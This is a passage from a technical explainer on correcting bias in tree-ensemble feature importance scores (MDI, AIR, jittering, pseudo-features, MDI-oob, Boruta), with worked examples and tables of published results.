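where r is the correlation between the feature and the response in a node of n_t cases. On noise this follows roughly a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom and averages 1. The corresponding statistic for a feature with K categories has K − 1 degrees of freedom and averages K − 1. A value of 19 is therefore unremarkable for a noise feature with 20 categories (p ≈ 0.46), but for a yes/no feature it would be overwhelming evidence (p ≈ 0.00001). The raw statistics are not comparable between features, but the p-values are.

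A continuous feature with 119 possible thresholds gets one test, like every other feature. The search over thresholds comes after the choice of feature, so it can't influence that choice. The p-values also account for how many cases have a value for the feature, so missing values give it no advantage.

The adjustment in the second step replaces a p-value P with 1 − (1 − P)^m, where m is the number of features. With five features, a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.096, so the node stays a leaf. In an example with 150 cases, one informative feature and one noise feature, the tree splits once, on the informative feature, into leaves of 96 and 54 cases.

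Strobl and colleagues built forests from such trees, growing each tree on a subsample of 0.632n cases drawn without replacement, because the duplicates in a bootstrap sample distort the p-values. In the null case of the five-feature experiment, conditional inference forests grown on bootstrap samples still split more often on features with more categories, while those grown on subsamples split on all five noise features about equally often.

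These trees do not choose splits by impurity, so Strobl and colleagues scored the features by permutation importance instead. In the null case, its average was close to zero for both kinds of forest. In ordinary forests, however, the scores of features with many categories varied much more from one data set to the next, so such a feature could easily come first by luck. The spread was more even in conditional inference forests with subsampling. In the power case, they identified the informative feature X2 more often and also predicted better:

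| Effect size r | X2 ranked first, ordinary forest | X2 ranked first, conditional forest | Errors, ordinary forest | Errors, conditional forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 37% | 49.5% | 48.8% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 73% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 94% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.20 | 93% | 99% | 40.3% | 33.8% |

A random ranking of five features would put X2 first 20% of the time, so the ordinary forest did no better than chance when the effect was weakest. When the effect was strongest, the conditional forest closed most of the gap to the best possible error rate of 30%. On the RNA editing data, the error rate fell only slightly, from 29.0% to 27.9%.

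The tests are slow, however. In a comparison by Li and Melikechi with 1,000 cases, 50 features and 100 trees, a conditional inference forest took 363 seconds and an ordinary forest took 1.2 seconds.

They can also miss effects, because r measures only linear association. A feature that raises the response equally at both ends of its range can have a correlation near zero. This may be why the AUC of conditional inference forests fell from 0.92 to 0.82 in Li and Melikechi's simulations when the continuous features had a bell-shaped effect instead of a linear one. The ordinary forest's AUC stayed at 0.80.

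### Honest trees

An honest tree uses one part of its sample to choose the splits and another to estimate the mean response in each node. In the earlier example of a split on noise, the ten cases used to choose the split were 75% positive on one side and 33% positive on the other. If fresh cases go down the same branches, both sides have the same expected share of positives, so a similar difference would appear only by chance.

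According to Loecher, this removes the split bias but makes predictions worse, because fewer cases are available for each task. If the tree divides its sample in half, the mean in a given leaf is computed from half as many cases and has twice the variance.

Honesty removes the bias from the node means, but not automatically from MDI. The algorithm still chooses splits greedily on the first part of the sample, so it still prefers features with many thresholds. When impurity reductions are computed on the second part, each split on noise has an expected reduction of σ²/n, where n is the number of cases from that part in the node. This is smaller than the expected reduction on the data used to choose the split, but it is positive, so features that the tree splits on more often accumulate a larger total. Li and colleagues make the same point about impurity reductions computed directly on OOB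 cases. An unbiased score has to combine the two parts of the sample so that chance differences can cancel.

### Cross-validated splits in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones. By default, each tree uses all the training cases, so there are no OOB cases for checking its splits. In *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, Adler and Painsky (2021) object to significance tests because they are slow when repeated over a long sequence of trees, and because the feature with the smallest p-value is not necessarily the one that best predicts new cases.

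Their algorithm uses cross-validation to choose the feature at every node. It randomly divides the node's cases into five equal groups. For each feature, it finds the best split on four groups, measures the error of that split on the fifth, and repeats this until it has held out each group once. It then takes the feature with the lowest average error and sets the split using all the cases in the node. If that error is higher than the node's impurity, the node becomes a leaf. A categorical feature with a different value for every case can't pass this test, because the held-out categories never occur in the other four groups.

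Adler and Painsky adapted the five-feature experiment to 6,000 cases, with one continuous feature and four categorical ones with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. They compared their boosting method with a plain implementation and the packages LightGBM and CatBoost. In the null case, the plain implementation and LightGBM gave almost 90% of the total impurity importance to the features with 50 and 100 categories. Their cross-validated trees made no splits, so every feature scored zero.

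They then made the feature with 10 categories informative, with a 70% chance of a positive response in half of its categories and 30% in the others. Its share of the impurity importance was 37% in the plain version, 42% in LightGBM, 91% in CatBoost and 99.5% with cross-validated splits.

On real data it is less clear which score is right. One data set records whether 32,769 requests for access to a company resource were approved, and the resource's ID has 7,518 categories, or about four requests each. Every method except the cross-validated one gave this ID a large importance. The plain version and LightGBM predicted better without the ID, so they had clearly overfitted. But CatBoost had the lowest error, and Adler and Painsky accept that using the ID may have helped it. A score of zero from cross-validated splits means that no split on the feature passed the test, but the feature may still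 be useful to a model that encodes its categories differently.

Overfitting was far worse in a sample of 30,000 online advertisements, half of them clicked. The plain version gave nearly all the importance to the device's IP address, which had 25,573 categories. The model's log-loss (a measure of error for predicted probabilities) was 0.915, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every case. The cross-validated version scored 0.616, almost the same as CatBoost. Across ten data sets, with fixed settings, the cross-validated version had the lowest error on only one but was usually close to the best.

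### An unbiased gain for boosting

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, correct the score itself as well as the choice of splits. Boosting software measures a split by its gain, the reduction in the loss function. For each case, let g and h be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and let G and H be their sums over a node. The usual gain is

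$$\mathrm{Gain}=\frac{1}{2n}\left(G_L\,\frac{G_L}{H_L}+G_R\,\frac{G_R}{H_R}-G\,\frac{G}{H}\right).$$

Like the impurity reduction, it is never negative. Each term multiplies a sum G by a ratio G/H from the same cases, so chance deviations are squared and cannot cancel. The unbiased gain takes the ratios from separate validation cases, marked with a prime:

$$\mathrm{Gain}_{\mathrm{ub}}=\frac{1}{2n}\left(G_L\,\frac{G'_L}{H'_L}+G_R\,\frac{G'_R}{H'_R}-G\,\frac{G'}{H'}\right).$$

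If the feature is independent of the response within the node, the three validation ratios have the same expected value. The expected gain is that value times G_L + G_R − G, and it is zero because G_L + G_R = G. The ratios have the same expected value only if the algorithm randomly draws the same number of validation cases from the node and from each child.

The earlier example of a split on noise shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the current prediction is 0.5 for all ten cases. For each case, g is the prediction minus the response and h is 1, so G_L = −1, G_R = 1 and G = 0. The usual gain is (1/4 + 1/6)/20 = 0.021, half the impurity reduction of 0.042. If the validation cases have 60% positives on the left and 40% on the right, the left side has the higher share, as in training, and the unbiased gain is +0.01. If the shares are reversed, the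 gain is −0.01. On noise both outcomes are equally likely, so the unbiased gain averages to zero.

Zhang and colleagues simulated data with a yes/no feature that contributed at most 0.25% of the variance in the response, and two noise features, one with six categories and one continuous. The usual gain ranked both noise features above the yes/no feature. The unbiased gain ranked the yes/no feature first, and the noise features' scores averaged zero.

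The full method, UnbiasedGBM, also changes how the trees grow. It divides the training data into three equal parts. The first part sets the best threshold for each feature, the second decides which feature to split on, and the third gives the unbiased gain of that split. If the gain is zero or negative, the algorithm does not make the split, but it still counts the negative gain towards the feature's importance, because otherwise only the gains that happened to be positive would count.

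The predictions improved even though each part holds only a third of the data. On 60 classification data sets, UnbiasedGBM had an average rank of 1.72 among four methods, ahead of CatBoost (2.43), LightGBM (2.85) and XGBoost (3.00), another popular boosting package. Most of the improvement came from setting the threshold and choosing the feature on different data. Zhang and colleagues excluded data sets on which LightGBM already did very well, so the comparison covers problems where there was room to improve.

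### Adding noise to the categories

Li and Melikechi leave the trees as they are and change the data. Their method, jittering, adds a small random number to every value of every categorical feature. If the categories have integer codes, the new value for case i and feature k is

$$\tilde z_{ik}=z_{ik}+u_{ik},\qquad u_{ik}\sim\mathrm{Unif}(-\delta,\delta).$$

A yes/no feature then takes values around 0 and around 1, all of them different. In a node of 100 cases, it has 99 possible thresholds, as many as a continuous feature. As long as δ is below 0.5, one of these thresholds still separates the zeros from the ones, so no information is lost. The other 98 divide cases within a category at random.

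The power case of the five-feature experiment shows why these useless thresholds help. Without jittering, X2 scores 0.04 and ranks below the four noise features, which share the remaining variance of 0.21. With jittering, the tree can keep splitting on X2, so X2 also gets a share of that variance. If all five features share it equally, each gets 0.042. X2 then scores 0.082, about twice as much as a noise feature.

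An analyst can jitter the data once, before growing the forest, or draw new noise for every tree. Li and Melikechi compared both versions with other methods in their simulations with 25 continuous and 25 yes/no features, five of each informative. In the correlated settings, each continuous feature had a correlation of about 0.71 with one yes/no feature. One of the other methods was unbiased feature importance (UFI), a correction based on OOB cases. The average AUC for feature ranking over 100 trials was as follows:

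| Method | Independent, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, jittered once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, jittered per tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| UFI | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
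| XGBoost, jittered once | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A ranking that places every continuous feature above every yes/no feature, but is otherwise perfect, has an AUC of 0.75. The ordinary forest had an AUC of 0.80 in the independent settings, which suggests that it ranked features of the same type well and mainly made mistakes when comparing features of different types.

Drawing new noise for each tree worked slightly better than jittering once, probably because a lucky draw then affects only one tree. Li and Melikechi still recommend jittering once, since it works with any software and needs no change to the algorithm.

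Jittering made little difference for XGBoost, and three of the four averages fell slightly. This is probably because jittering gives categorical noise features more thresholds without removing any from continuous ones. In a forest grown to purity, the features always share the whole variance of the sample, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. But XGBoost normally limits the depth of its trees, so extra thresholds can increase the total noise it fits.

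The strength of the noise hardly matters. Varying δ from 0.000001 to 0.1 changed the forest's average AUC by at most 0.006. This is expected because splits depend only on the order of the values, and any δ below 0.5 keeps the categories in order and shuffles the cases within them. The integer codes do matter for unordered categories. A threshold can separate codes 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, but not 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, so integer coding would prevent some software from making splits that it could otherwise make in one step.

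### Jittering on real data

Li and Melikechi developed the method after noticing that forests ranked cancer stage, a well-established predictor of survival, below dozens or even hundreds of other features. In one of their data sets, the task is to predict whether 306 patients with bladder cancer survive to 18 months, using 423 microRNA measurements, age and stage, which has three levels. Over 50 random seeds, an ordinary forest gave stage a median rank of 36 among the 425 features. With jittering, either once or per tree, its median rank was 1, and it ranked first with nearly every seed. UFI gave it a median rank of 2.5. The conditional inference forest did no better than the ordinary one, giving it a median rank of 40.5. Because this example prompted the method, it is a limited test of how well the method works.

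A broader test used seven public data sets. To each, Li and Melikechi added a shuffled copy of every feature, which removes its association with the response. They then applied a selection procedure that chooses features from importance scores while aiming for a set false discovery rate, the expected share of noise among the selected features. With a target of 10%, it selected the following numbers of shuffled copies, averaged over ten trials:

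| Data set | Shuffled copies added | Random forest | Random forest, jittered | XGBoost | XGBoost, jittered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSAR Biodegradation | 41 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cylinder Banding | 35 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hypothyroid | 25 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| German Credit | 20 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SAheart | 9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
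| Titanic | 8 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Selecting no noise is useful only if the procedure still finds the informative features, which it mostly did with the jittered forest. In the Cylinder Banding data, on a printing defect, the procedure selected all five process controls with the jittered forest. With the ordinary forest it selected none of them, but did select the customer's name, which has 71 values. In the SAheart data, the procedure missed family history, a known risk factor for heart disease, only with the ordinary forest. In the Hypothyroid data, however, jittering led the procedure to drop two clinically informative features, one of which records whether the patient takes thyroxine.

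Jittering also helped XGBoost at this task. In the simulations, selection based on ordinary XGBoost tended to exceed the target false discovery rate, while selection based on the jittered version stayed within it and performed best overall.

To check whether jittering harms predictions, Li and Melikechi compared jittered and ordinary models on 51 data sets. They excluded those on which both models were almost always right, which left 33. The median ratio of the jittered model's error to the ordinary model's was 1.00 for random forests and 0.99 for XGBoost. For half of the data sets, the random forest ratio was between 0.93 and 1.02. The extra thresholds increased the running time for 8,000 cases from 9.0 to 14.8 seconds.

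### Equal scores for noise features

Jittering is meant to give all features the same chance to fit noise, and it does so exactly for independent noise features. A tree's splits depend only on how each feature orders the cases, and a noise feature without ties puts them in random order, whatever its distribution. Once jittering has removed the ties, a yes/no noise feature therefore has the same expected score as a continuous one. The expected scores can differ if the features are related to one another.

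All noise features have the same expected score, which is above zero. In the null case, a jittered tree grown to purity divides the whole variance of its sample among the features. With five features and a yes/no response, each receives about 0.05 on average, more than the 0.04 that X2 explains in the power case. The scores of informative features also include a share of the noise. In the earlier model Y = X + Z + ε, X and jittered Z each score 1.5, although each contributes only 1.

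The ranking can therefore be right even when the scores are too high, and some feature ranks first even when none is informative. In the bladder cancer data, stage ranks first after jittering, but the scores alone do not show which of the other 424 features are informative.

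## Can permuted copies of the features correct the score?

Jittering gives all noise features the same expected score, but that score is above zero, and analysts don't know how far above. They can estimate it by shuffling each feature's values, which keeps the feature's cardinality and number of possible splits but removes its association with the response. A forest that can split on both the original and the shuffled copy will fit noise with either one, so the copy's importance estimates how much of the original's importance comes from chance.

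### Pseudo-features

Sandri and Zuccolotto (2010), in *Analysis and correction of bias in Total Decrease in Node Impurity measures*, extend to regression a correction that they had proposed for classification trees in 2008. They call a split informative if the feature would still reduce impurity in that node with unlimited data, and uninformative if the reduction is pure chance. The MDI of a feature k is then the sum of two parts:

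$$\mathrm{MDI}(k)=\mu_k+\varepsilon_k ,$$

where μ_k comes from informative splits and ε_k from uninformative ones. In a simulated example with 16 cases and three yes/no features, a fully grown tree gives the features scores of 0.266, 0.233 and 0.077. The third is a noise feature, so its whole score is chance, and so is 0.053 of the second feature's score. Sandri and Zuccolotto could work this out because they had written the simulation. With real data nobody knows which splits are informative, so they estimate ε_k from shuffled copies, or pseudo-features:

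1. Shuffle the rows of the feature table, keeping each row intact, to get a pseudo-feature for every feature.
2. Place the p pseudo-features beside the p originals, leaving the response in its original order.
3. Grow a forest on all 2p features and compute their MDI.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, S times in all, and average the differences.

If X*_k is the pseudo-feature of X_k, the corrected score is

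$$\mathrm{MDI}_{\mathrm{corr}}(k)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[\mathrm{MDI}_s(X_k)-\mathrm{MDI}_s(X_k^{*})\big].$$

The correction works because, in a node where no feature has anything left to explain, the tree is about equally likely to split on X_k or its copy. Both are unrelated to the response there and have about the same number of possible splits.

In the earlier model Y = X + Z + ε, both features contribute 1, but ordinary MDI tends to 2 for the continuous X because X also receives the noise variance. With pseudo-features in the forest, X and its copy receive equal shares of that noise variance, so subtracting the copy's score leaves X with about 1. The yes/no feature Z scores 1, which is all real contribution, but its copy still picks up a little noise, so Z's corrected score is slightly too low.

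Sandri and Zuccolotto tested the correction on 400 simulated cases with nine features, two of them informative. Uncorrected MDI ranked three noise features, two continuous and one with 11 categories, above one of the informative ones. With only 25 shuffles, the corrected scores ranked the features in the right order. In a harder simulation with 50 cases and 200 features, the corrected scores averaged about zero for the 190 noise features and above zero for each of the ten informative ones.

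They also analysed data on 315 people, using 12 personal and dietary features to predict the level of retinol in the blood. Sex seemed to matter little before the correction, but afterwards it was among the top three features with age and alcohol consumption, in agreement with earlier studies. When they predicted the level of beta-carotene instead, the correction removed the apparent importance of fat and calorie intake. Alcohol consumption kept a high score, although earlier studies had not identified it as a predictor of beta-carotene.

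The drawback is computing time. The analysis of the blood data used 300 shuffles, and each required training a separate forest on twice as many features.

### Actual impurity reduction

Nembrini and colleagues get the correction from a single forest, without storing any copies. Their score is called actual impurity reduction (AIR), and the algorithm is a small change to the way a forest grows:

1. Before growing the forest, draw one random reordering of the case IDs.
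2. At each node, draw the candidate features from the numbers 1 to 2p instead of 1 to p.
3. If a number j is at most p, use feature j as usual. If it is larger, use feature j − p, but give each case the value that belongs to its partner in the reordering.
4. Split on the best candidate. Add the weighted impurity reduction to the feature's score if the split used the original values, and subtract it if the split used the reordered ones.

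Suppose the reordering pairs passenger 3 with passenger 57. When a node splits on the reordered version of age, passenger 3 goes left or right according to passenger 57's age. The algorithm only looks up a different row, so the data take up no more memory.

In the null case, the AIR score of every feature is symmetric around zero. The response is unrelated to either version of the features, so swapping the original table and the reordered one doesn't change the distribution of the data. A score of +0.01 is therefore as likely as one of −0.01. The split on noise in the example, which added 0.004 to a feature's MDI, would be as likely to subtract 0.004 from its AIR score as to add it.

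Nembrini and colleagues checked this in a million simulated data sets for each of three designs. Each data set had 100 cases and ten noise features. Depending on the design, the features were genetic markers with different variant frequencies, categorical features with 2 to 30 categories, or a mixture of types. Ordinary impurity importance showed its known biases in all three designs, while AIR was centred on zero for every feature.

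The bias among genetic markers contradicts Sandri and Zuccolotto's remark that genome-wide studies would need no correction because all their features are of the same kind. Using pseudo-features would also be slow in such studies. On a data set with 380,157 markers from 364 people, one ordinary forest took 439 seconds, so 300 repeats would take about 37 hours even if doubling the number of features added no time. AIR took nine minutes. The table gives the time in seconds to grow 5,000 trees and compute each score on one processor thread. Hold-out importance is a version of permutation importance that uses two forests.

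| Score | Leukaemia, 7,129 genes | Breast cancer, 4,948 genes | Alzheimer's, 380,157 markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 3.7 | 4.2 | 439 |
| AIR | 3.9 | 5.5 | 536 |
| Permutation importance | 46.8 | 38.4 | 21,512 |
| Hold-out importance | 112.5 | 89.1 | 48,773 |

AIR gave almost the same scores as permutation importance on real DNA sequences, where the task was to recognise the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches. The median correlation was 0.995. However, all 180 features in that data set are yes/no, so it does not test the bias towards high cardinality.

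AIR is available in ranger, an R package for random forests. The package warns users who try to make predictions with a forest grown for AIR, because some of the forest's splits use reordered values and are useless for prediction. The problem is worst when each node has few candidates. With five features and two candidates per node, both candidates are reordered versions 22% of the time, so the tree has to split on one of them. Nembrini and colleagues therefore recommend growing a separate forest for prediction.

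### Shuffling the response

A corrected score above zero can still be due to chance, so several methods use shuffling to compute p-values. Altmann and colleagues proposed one in 2010 that works with any importance score, even a biased one. It shuffles the response instead of the features, grows a new forest, and records every feature's score, repeating this many times to get a set of null scores for each feature. A feature's p-value is the share of its null scores that exceed its score on the real data. An analyst can also fit a normal or other distribution to the null scores and compute the p-value from that.

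This corrects for cardinality because it compares each feature only with its own null scores. An ID number may have a high MDI, but it will also have a high MDI when the responses are shuffled. In 2025, *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data* applied a modified version of the method to Gini importance in a study on detecting hepatitis C in serum samples.

Shuffling the response breaks its association with every feature at once, so the null hypothesis is that no feature is related to the response. This differs from the hypothesis that one particular feature is uninformative while others are informative. In the power case of the five-feature experiment, 30% of responses are positive in one category of X2 and 70% in the other. X2 explains 0.04 of the total variance of 0.25, and the remaining 0.21 is noise that the trees can fit. After shuffling, all 0.25 is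 noise, so an uninformative feature's null scores need not match its scores in the forest trained on the unshuffled response.

Hapfelmeier and Ulm test the narrower hypothesis by shuffling one feature at a time and leaving the others intact. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, point out how much computation this takes. Hapfelmeier and Ulm grew 400 forests for each feature they tested, so testing 7,129 genes would take almost three million forests.

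### P-values from negative scores

Janitza and colleagues avoid these repeated forests by using the noise features already in the data. If a score is symmetric around zero for noise features, its negative values show how far chance alone can move it in either direction. Their test has three steps:

1. Compute an importance score that is symmetric around zero for noise features.
2. Collect all the negative scores, all the zeros, and a mirror image of the negative scores with the sign reversed. Together they form the null distribution.
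3. The p-value of a feature is the share of the null distribution that lies above its score.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 features have negative scores and 20 score exactly zero. The null distribution then has 820 values. If eight of them are above a feature's score, the feature's p-value is 8/820, or about 0.01.

The null hypothesis is that shuffling the feature's values does not make the trees' predictions worse. The test can reject this hypothesis for a feature that has no effect of its own but is correlated with one that does. Janitza and colleagues describe all such procedures as heuristics rather than tests in the strict sense, because it is unclear what population quantity an importance score estimates.

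Ordinary MDI cannot be used in the first step because it is never negative. Permutation importance on OOB cases can be negative, but the scores of noise features are skewed, with a longer positive tail. Janitza and colleagues suspect the skew arises because the trees share training cases, so a feature that separates the classes by luck in one tree's sample tends to do so in others. They therefore use hold-out importance, which splits the data into two halves, grows a forest on each half, and measures its permutation importance on the other half. The two forests share no training cases, and the scores of noise features were close to symmetric.

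To measure the test's false positive rate, they shuffled the responses in five genomic data sets with 60 to 102 patients and 2,000 to 7,129 features. At a significance level of 5%, the test flagged about 5% of the features. The version with OOB permutation importance flagged about 10% when they reduced the data to 100 features. Altmann's method also flagged close to 5% when it used the share of null scores directly, but with a fitted normal distribution it flagged far too few features in the full data sets. When they simulated real effects on uncorrelated features, the new test found at least as many informative features as Altmann's method, though all the methods missed most of them in the full data sets.

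AIR is also symmetric in the null case, so Nembrini and colleagues used it instead of hold-out importance in the first step. They simulated responses that depended on 80 features in each of three genetic data sets. Tests with AIR flagged at most about 5% of the noise features. These tests found about as many informative features as tests with hold-out importance in the two gene expression data sets, and more in the genome-wide data set.

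The mirrored distribution requires many noise features. A table with ten features might have only three negative scores, too few to estimate a p-value. For such cases, Nembrini and colleagues suggest combining AIR with Altmann's method or adding artificial noise features to the data.

### Boruta's shadow features

*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) also uses shuffled copies, but to decide which features to keep. Its algorithm, Boruta, adds a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow, grows a forest, and records which original features score higher than the best shadow. It repeats this with new shadows. According to *Is Boruta dead?*, a Train in Data tutorial that follows the source code, Boruta uses a two-sided binomial test to decide whether a feature has scored higher than the best shadow often enough.

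The null hypothesis of that test is that the feature outscores the best shadow in half of the runs. Before any adjustment for testing many features, nine wins in ten runs give a p-value of 0.02 and eight wins give 0.11. The package confirms features that win significantly more than half of the time, rejects those that win significantly less often, and marks the rest as tentative. A noise feature should outscore its own shadow about half of the time but the best of 50 shadows much less often, so the procedure is unlikely to confirm it.

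However, Boruta does not subtract anything from the scores, so a biased score stays biased. If an analyst runs it with MDI, a yes/no feature has to outscore the shadows of continuous features and of features with 20 categories. An informative feature such as X2 in the five-feature experiment could easily fail. The runs are also not independent evidence, because they all use the same cases and responses. If a noise feature is associated with the response by chance in this sample, it has the same advantage in every run.

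*Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on 26 data sets by training models on the 5 to 20 features that each method ranked highest. Boruta came 12th for prediction accuracy, behind plain impurity importance in sixth place. It was among the four most stable methods, selecting similar features when the training data changed. On 24 further data sets it came sixth of 13. The benchmark doesn't measure how well Boruta excludes noise, and it favours methods designed to find a small set of features without duplicates, whereas Boruta is designed to find every relevant feature.

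### Equal means, unequal spread

*Variable Importance Scores* calls a method unbiased if all features have the same mean score when they are independent of the response. AIR satisfies this definition, which covers only average scores over many data sets. An analyst ranks features using one data set, so the spread of the scores also matters.

The spread is larger for features with more possible splits. Nembrini and colleagues saw this in their simulation with mixed feature types, for AIR as well as for permutation importance. Loecher found the same in the five-feature experiment. AIR ranked the informative yes/no feature first on average, but the scores of the noise features with 10 and especially 20 categories varied so much between data sets that one of these features would sometimes come first. Loecher's explanation is that a feature with more categories has fewer cases in each, so the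 quality of its splits varies more. In a larger simulation with 50 features, AIR's AUC for feature ranking was 0.68, compared with 0.10 for MDI.

A noise feature whose score averages zero can still outrank an informative feature, and does so more often if its score varies more. Suppose an informative feature's score averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and two noise features' scores average zero with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the first noise feature outranks the informative one in 8% of data sets and the second does in 26%.

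Growing more trees doesn't remove the variation that comes from the permuted copies, because AIR reorders the data once for the whole forest and every tree uses the same copies. Averaging over many reorderings, as Sandri and Zuccolotto do, removes most of this variation. It can't remove the variation in the original feature's score, which depends on the feature's chance association with the response in the sample. If the two sources of variation are independent and equally large, averaging at best halves the variance of the corrected score.

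Unequal spread also affects the test with mirrored scores, which uses one null distribution for all features. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for half of the noise features and 3 for the other half, a test at the 5% level flags about 10% of the second group and almost none of the first. Janitza and colleagues used only continuous features to avoid such complications, so their results don't show how the test performs on mixed data. Altmann's method is less vulnerable because each feature has its own null distribution.

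Shuffling also breaks the dependence between a copy and the other original features. Sandri and Zuccolotto shuffle whole rows, which preserves only the associations among the copies. In one of their simulations, a continuous feature had no effect of its own but was correlated with an informative feature. Its copy lacked that correlation, so subtracting the copy's score left the feature with too much importance.

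## How do out-of-bag samples correct impurity importance?

Permuted copies estimate how much of a feature's score comes from chance. Out-of-bag (OOB) cases can also be used to check for chance, because each tree leaves out about 37% of the training cases and their responses don't influence its splits. If a split reflects a real association, the responses of the OOB cases in its two children should differ in the same direction as those of the in-bag cases, but if the tree found the split by luck, they could just as well differ in the opposite direction. Several corrections use this idea, but some ways of comparing OOB and in-bag cases leave the bias in place or even reverse it.

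### Impurity recomputed on OOB cases

The obvious approach is to send the OOB cases down each tree and compute the usual impurity reductions from their responses. Write μ for the mean in-bag response in a node, μ′ for the mean OOB response, and w_L and w_R for the shares of cases that go left and right. To keep the formulas short, assume for now that these shares are the same for in-bag and OOB cases. The reduction on OOB cases is

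$$\Delta'(t)=w_L\,\mu_L'^2+w_R\,\mu_R'^2-\mu_t'^2 .$$

In the example split on a noise feature, 75% of the four in-bag cases on the left and 33% of the six on the right were positive. Suppose ten OOB cases also divide four and six, but 25% are positive on the left and 67% on the right. The OOB impurity reduction is 0.4·0.0625 + 0.6·0.444 − 0.25 = 0.042, the same as the in-bag reduction, so the feature gets full credit for the split even though the OOB cases show the opposite pattern.

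Loecher makes the same objection with the example of a node where 20% of in-bag cases but 90% of out-of-bag cases are positive. The node's out-of-bag impurity is low even though the tree's prediction there is badly wrong.

The bias also remains on average. As with honest trees, the expected reduction for a noise feature is σ²/n′, where n′ is the number of OOB cases in the node. In a rough calculation with 100 cases and a continuous response, a fully grown tree has about 63 leaves, one for each distinct in-bag case. The other 37 cases land in perhaps 25 of those leaves. Only OOB cases that share a leaf can differ from their leaf's OOB mean, so the splits account for about two thirds of the OOB variance even if every feature is noise. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found that the method ranked features hardly better than ordinary MDI.

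Loecher removes the average bias with the standard correction for a sample variance, multiplying the OOB impurity of every node by n′/(n′ − 1). The expected impurity is then σ² in the parent and in both children, so the expected reduction for a noise feature is zero. In the example, however, the corrected reduction is +0.018 whether the OOB cases agree with the in-bag cases or contradict them. The reduction averages to zero only because it is negative when the two children look alike. The correction is also undefined for a node with a single OOB case, which is common deep in a tree.

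Importance scores for other kinds of forest may have the same problem. *Splitting the Difference* (2026) proposes an importance score for causal forests, which estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people. The score replaces the impurity reduction with a criterion computed on validation cases. The default criterion measures only how much the effect differs between the child nodes, and it apparently can't be negative. If so, chance differences in the validation cases can't cancel out under this criterion either.

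### MDI as a covariance

A better correction starts from a different formula for MDI. Li and colleagues proved that the MDI of a feature in one tree is the average, over the in-bag cases, of the feature's path contribution multiplied by the response:

$$\mathrm{MDI}(k,T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{in-bag}} f_{T,k}(x_i)\,y_i .$$

It is enough to check this for one split. A case that goes left receives the contribution μ_L − μ_t, and a case that goes right receives μ_R − μ_t. The responses on the left add up to n_L μ_L, and those on the right to n_R μ_R. The sum of contribution times response over the node is therefore

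$$n_L(\mu_L-\mu_t)\mu_L+n_R(\mu_R-\mu_t)\mu_R = n_L\mu_L^2+n_R\mu_R^2-n_t\mu_t^2 = n_t\,\Delta(t).$$

The first step uses n_L μ_L + n_R μ_R = n_t μ_t. Dividing by n gives the weighted reduction that this split adds to MDI, and summing over all splits on the feature gives the identity.

In the example, each case on the left has a contribution of +0.25 and each case on the right has −0.167. The response is coded as 1 or 0, so only the cases coded 1 count toward the sum. There are three on the left and two on the right, which gives 3·0.25 − 2·0.167 = 0.417. Dividing by the ten cases gives 0.042, as before.

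Because the contributions sum to zero over the in-bag cases, this average is also the covariance between the contributions and the responses. MDI measures how closely a feature's contributions follow the responses. The tree computed those contributions from the same responses, so even a noise feature has a positive covariance.

The identity also applies to a response with several classes. If each class has its own 0/1 column, the column variances add up to the Gini index, so an analyst can apply the formula to each column and add the results.

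### MDI-oob

To remove the circularity, Li and colleagues keep the contributions, which come from the in-bag cases, but multiply them by the responses of the OOB cases:

$$\text{MDI-oob}(k,T)=\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{OOB}} f_{T,k}(x_i)\,y_i .$$

Here n′ is the number of OOB cases for the whole tree, and the forest's score is the average over its trees. By the same algebra as before, the value of one split is

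$$C(t)=w_L\,\mu_L\mu_L'+w_R\,\mu_R\mu_R'-\mu_t\mu_t' = w_L w_R\,(\mu_L-\mu_R)(\mu_L'-\mu_R').$$

The ordinary impurity reduction, w_L w_R (μ_L − μ_R)², is never negative because it squares the difference between the child means. C(t) replaces one of the two factors of (μ_L − μ_R) with the same difference computed on the OOB cases, so it is negative whenever the two differences have opposite signs. The unbiased gain that Zhang and colleagues use for boosting has the same structure.

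With the reversed OOB shares, the example split scores 0.4·0.75·0.25 + 0.6·0.333·0.667 − 0.5·0.5 = −0.042. If half of the OOB cases in each child are positive, the split scores zero.

The OOB cases reverse the in-bag pattern because the feature has no association with the response in the combined data. Of the 20 cases, four of the eight on the left and six of the twelve on the right are positive, so both shares are 50%. When a tree finds an accidental pattern in part of such data, the remaining cases must show the opposite pattern. A noise feature can therefore have a negative score even after averaging over many trees. If the full sample happens to contain an accidental association, both parts tend to show it and the score is positive. The scores average close to zero only over many data sets.

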